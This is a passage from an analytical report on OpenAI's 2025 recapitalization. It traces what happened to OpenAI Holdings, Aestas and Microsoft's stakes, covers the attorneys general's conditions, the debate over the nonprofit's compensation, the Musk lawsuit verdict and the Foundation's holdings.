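None of these allegations concerned the power to cancel units. They covered OpenAI's contracts generally, so the release that Vox published is only a partial test of them. That release required employees to get the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing proprietary information, but a separate paragraph allowed them to give information to any federal agency, which weakens the first two allegations as applied to that document. The allegation about financial rewards fits the release better, because employees waived money they might recover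 through a government investigation, and many would have taken that to include a whistleblower award.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect OpenAI's contracts, fine the company for each improper contract and make it tell staff about their right to report violations. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, their lawyer said the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of any revised agreements by 15 August.

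## Establishing what the 2025 recapitalization did to OpenAI Holdings

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI exchanged the capped interests of its investors and employees for ordinary stock in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI Holdings continued as a subsidiary of that company, but the nonprofit, employees and investors no longer held their main stakes in it.

### Why OpenAI replaced the capped interests

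OpenAI first planned a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation (PBC) and become a significant shareholder in it.

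OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. Altman said that a PBC would be "a more understandable structure" and that better access to capital would make acquisitions easier (Fortune, 2025). He also argued that the caps had suited a world where one company might dominate AGI, but not one with many competitors, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

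The old structure was hard to understand. Levine (2025) explained in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that different investors were entitled to different cash flows from OpenAI's future profits. To price a new stake, an investor had to estimate how much everyone else could take before reaching their caps. Ordinary stock avoids this problem because each share has the same claim.

Large investments also seem to have depended on the change. The October 2024 investors had reportedly insisted on removing the cap. In spring 2025, SoftBank and other investors committed up to $40 billion more. TBPN Digest (2025), an online news digest, linked SoftBank's $30 billion to the new structure. This is weak evidence, but the timing is consistent with it. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) dated the final closing to the end of 2025, two months after the recapitalization, and put the total at $41 billion.

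### What the owners received

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the exchange was complete. OpenAI gave the percentages below. The dollar amounts assume a total value of $500 billion, which is consistent with the value OpenAI gave for the nonprofit's stake.

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | 26% | $130 billion |
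| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require growth of about 17% a year. The amount of equity will increase with the share price, but OpenAI's public description doesn't include a formula for the number of shares.

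The investor in the earlier example, who kept $1 billion of a $15 billion distribution under a 100-times cap, would keep $1.5 billion with an uncapped 10% stake.

### Where OpenAI Holdings is now

The main evidence for OpenAI Holdings' new position is the disclosure that OpenAI filed in *Musk v. Altman* on 5 November 2025. The filing is document 349 on the court's docket, titled "Supplemental and Amended Rule 7.1 Corporate Disclosure Statement". Domdomegg quotes the relevant lines, which give this chain:

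1. OpenAI Group PBC
2. OpenAI Holdings, LLC
3. OAI Corporation
4. OpenAI Global, LLC, with OpenAI Global HoldCo, Inc. as a second parent
5. OpenAI OpCo, LLC

OpenAI therefore added a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, above OpenAI Holdings and left most of the companies below it in place. The nonprofit was once a member of OpenAI Holdings, but its main stake is now one level higher, in OpenAI Group.

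OpenAI called OpenAI Holdings a "subsidiary" of OpenAI Group, but a subsidiary can have other owners. Domdomegg's chart still shows Aestas, LLC and individual investors as part-owners of OpenAI Holdings. However, the chart relies on Musk's 2024 complaint for those stakes, so it cannot show whether Aestas and the investors kept them after the exchange.

Microsoft's position is also unclear. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California form signed under penalty of perjury on 22 January, lists Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the members of OpenAI Global. Microsoft therefore still had a direct interest in the company below OpenAI Holdings three months after it was supposed to have received stock in the company at the top of the structure. Caproasia, a financial news site, describes Microsoft's 27% as a "converted diluted" figure. This could mean OpenAI counted an interest in OpenAI Global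 as if Microsoft had already converted it into stock.

The form does not mention OpenAI Global HoldCo. OpenAI may have removed that company after November or left it off the form. OAI Corporation was still a member of OpenAI Global in January 2026, so at least that part of the old chain remained.

### Whether Aestas still holds employees' interests

OpenAI says that employees now own ordinary stock, but it does not say whether they own it directly. According to the November disclosure, Aestas Management Company had no parent corporation and still owned Aestas, LLC. Both companies therefore existed at least a week after the exchange.

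Aestas Management Company may now hold stock in OpenAI Group on employees' behalf, or it may have passed the stock on to them and have little left to do. The disclosure is consistent with both, because a company owned by individuals has no parent corporation to report.

Whether the old cancellation terms could still affect employees depends on how they now hold their equity. If they still hold their interests through Aestas, its agreements may still limit what they can do with those interests. If they own stock directly, their rights depend on their stock agreements and OpenAI Group's rules.

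### Later traces of the company

In a court filing of 10 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed OpenAI Holdings and both Aestas companies among the defendants in Musk's suit. It also included "OpenAI, Inc." and "OpenAI L.P.", names that OpenAI had already dropped. Lawyers often keep the original party names in a case, so the list does not prove that any of the companies still existed.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) included OpenAI Holdings in a subpoena's definition of "OpenAI" that August. This is also weak evidence, since the definition covered OpenAI, LP as well. Neither document mentions a dissolution. A Delaware LLC legally ceases to exist when it files a certificate of cancellation, so the state's register would show whether OpenAI Holdings has filed one.

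### What replaced the old arrangements

The recapitalization moved the main functions of the old structure to OpenAI Group:

| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit acted through OpenAI GP, the manager | The Foundation appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors |
| Combining owners' interests | Most owners held interests through OpenAI Holdings | Owners have stock in OpenAI Group |
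| Investors' and employees' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's return | A small interest and all profit above the caps | 26% of the stock at closing and a warrant |
| Mission and profit | The mission came first | Directors weigh both, except on safety and security |

The Foundation's power over directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N Common Stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this power lasts as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. The Foundation could therefore keep control even if its 26% stake shrank.

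OpenAI GP, which the nonprofit used to own directly, is now a subsidiary of OpenAI Group. It may still manage some of the LLCs, but the Foundation would normally have to direct it through OpenAI Group's board.

### The attorneys general's conditions

California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments about how OpenAI would run the new structure. The most important ones affect control:

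- OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares.
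- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.
- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions. The coalition called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission. In a September 2026 follow-up, the coalition again called the safety duty the most important concession (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

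The safety duty is narrower than the old rule, which put the mission before profit in all of the company's business. The new duty rules out considering profit only in safety and security decisions, so its effect depends heavily on which decisions the directors put in that category.

At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also due to serve on OpenAI Group's board. Most of the people supervising the business for the charity would therefore be directors of both. The attorneys general required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, which still allows a large overlap.

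### The dispute over the nonprofit's compensation

Critics object that the nonprofit gave up most of the profit above the caps. It would once have received all of that profit, but with 26% of the stock it now receives 26%. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, formed partly out of concern about whether OpenAI would preserve its charitable assets for the public, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

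OpenAI answers that the nonprofit exchanged a remote claim for a large and immediate one. Taylor says it now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". OpenAI also says independent financial advisers helped its board, which approved the terms unanimously.

Jennings hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and made fair treatment of the nonprofit an aim of her review. Bonta's agreement not to object relied on the exchange being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. It also depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum gives a value for the claim the nonprofit surrendered.

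That value depends on the unpublished caps. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, the unsigned digest of the lawsuit, cites court papers for caps of $150 billion on Aestas's interest and more than $92 billion on investments apparently made by Microsoft. The $92 billion figure is far below the $500 billion that another digest gives for Microsoft's first investment alone. These figures need to be checked against the filings, but they suggest that OpenAI would have had to distribute hundreds of billions of dollars before the nonprofit received most of the profit.

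The following hypothetical example assumes that the caps total $500 billion and that the nonprofit receives nothing until everyone else has reached their cap. It leaves out the warrant and assumes that the Foundation keeps its 26%.

| Total distributed to owners | Nonprofit's old claim | 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
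| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stock is worth more to the nonprofit than the old claim if OpenAI is very successful, but less if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. The two sides can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the exchange, because they differ on how likely the last row is.

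Suppose that OpenAI will distribute either $400 billion or $5 trillion. If the larger amount has a 1% chance, the old claim is worth $45 billion on average and the stock about $116 billion. If it has a 10% chance, the old claim is worth $450 billion and the stock about $224 billion. The two are worth the same at a chance of about 3%, and nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to settle which is worth more.

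The old claim might not have paid anything for many years, which also supports OpenAI's position. According to leaked accounts reported by The Deep Dive (2026), OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion. OpenAI could also argue that without the new structure, it would not have raised enough money to reach the caps.

People disagree about how much the nonprofit gained by keeping control because they compare the recapitalization with different starting points. The attorneys general won a great deal for the nonprofit compared with OpenAI's first plan by keeping it in charge. But the nonprofit already had that power under the existing structure, so critics can reasonably refuse to count it as compensation for the lost profits.

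The critics have the stronger case about the outcomes OpenAI designed the caps for. If AGI creates extraordinary wealth, the nonprofit will now get a smaller share of it. The warrant would make up some of the difference, but outsiders cannot say how much without its formula.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

The day after the exchange, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Before the trial, Musk's *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) described his aim as preventing private interests from taking priority over the charity. If Musk had won, the court could have issued orders affecting the new structure, including OpenAI Holdings, a named defendant.

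On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the amount at stake at $150 billion.

The recapitalization therefore stayed in place, but the dismissal did not settle whether the nonprofit had received fair compensation. An appeal could revive the claims, so it is worth checking the docket before treating the case as finished.

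### A public offering and the Foundation's holdings

By May 2026, investors expected OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize its documents before any sale, amid questions about Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

A company can at first submit its registration statement to the SEC confidentially, but it must publish the document before it starts marketing the shares. The public version normally names the company's significant subsidiaries and largest stockholders, so it could show whether OpenAI Holdings is still part of the group and whether Aestas Management Company holds a large block of stock.

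The Foundation reported $14.7 million in total assets at the end of 2024. On its next tax return, it reported holding about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity at the end of 2025, along with rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, probably the warrant. The total of $167 billion made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

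The Foundation's stake can grow in value while its percentage falls, because OpenAI Group issues new shares when it raises money. Caproasia put the stake at $180 billion after OpenAI raised $110 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion. That would be between 21% and 25% of the company, depending on whether the valuation included the new money.

Most of this wealth is not available to spend. The Foundation has committed $25 billion, initially to health and to protecting society against AI risks, but it would have to sell stock or receive dividends to pay for most of that. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million in grants.
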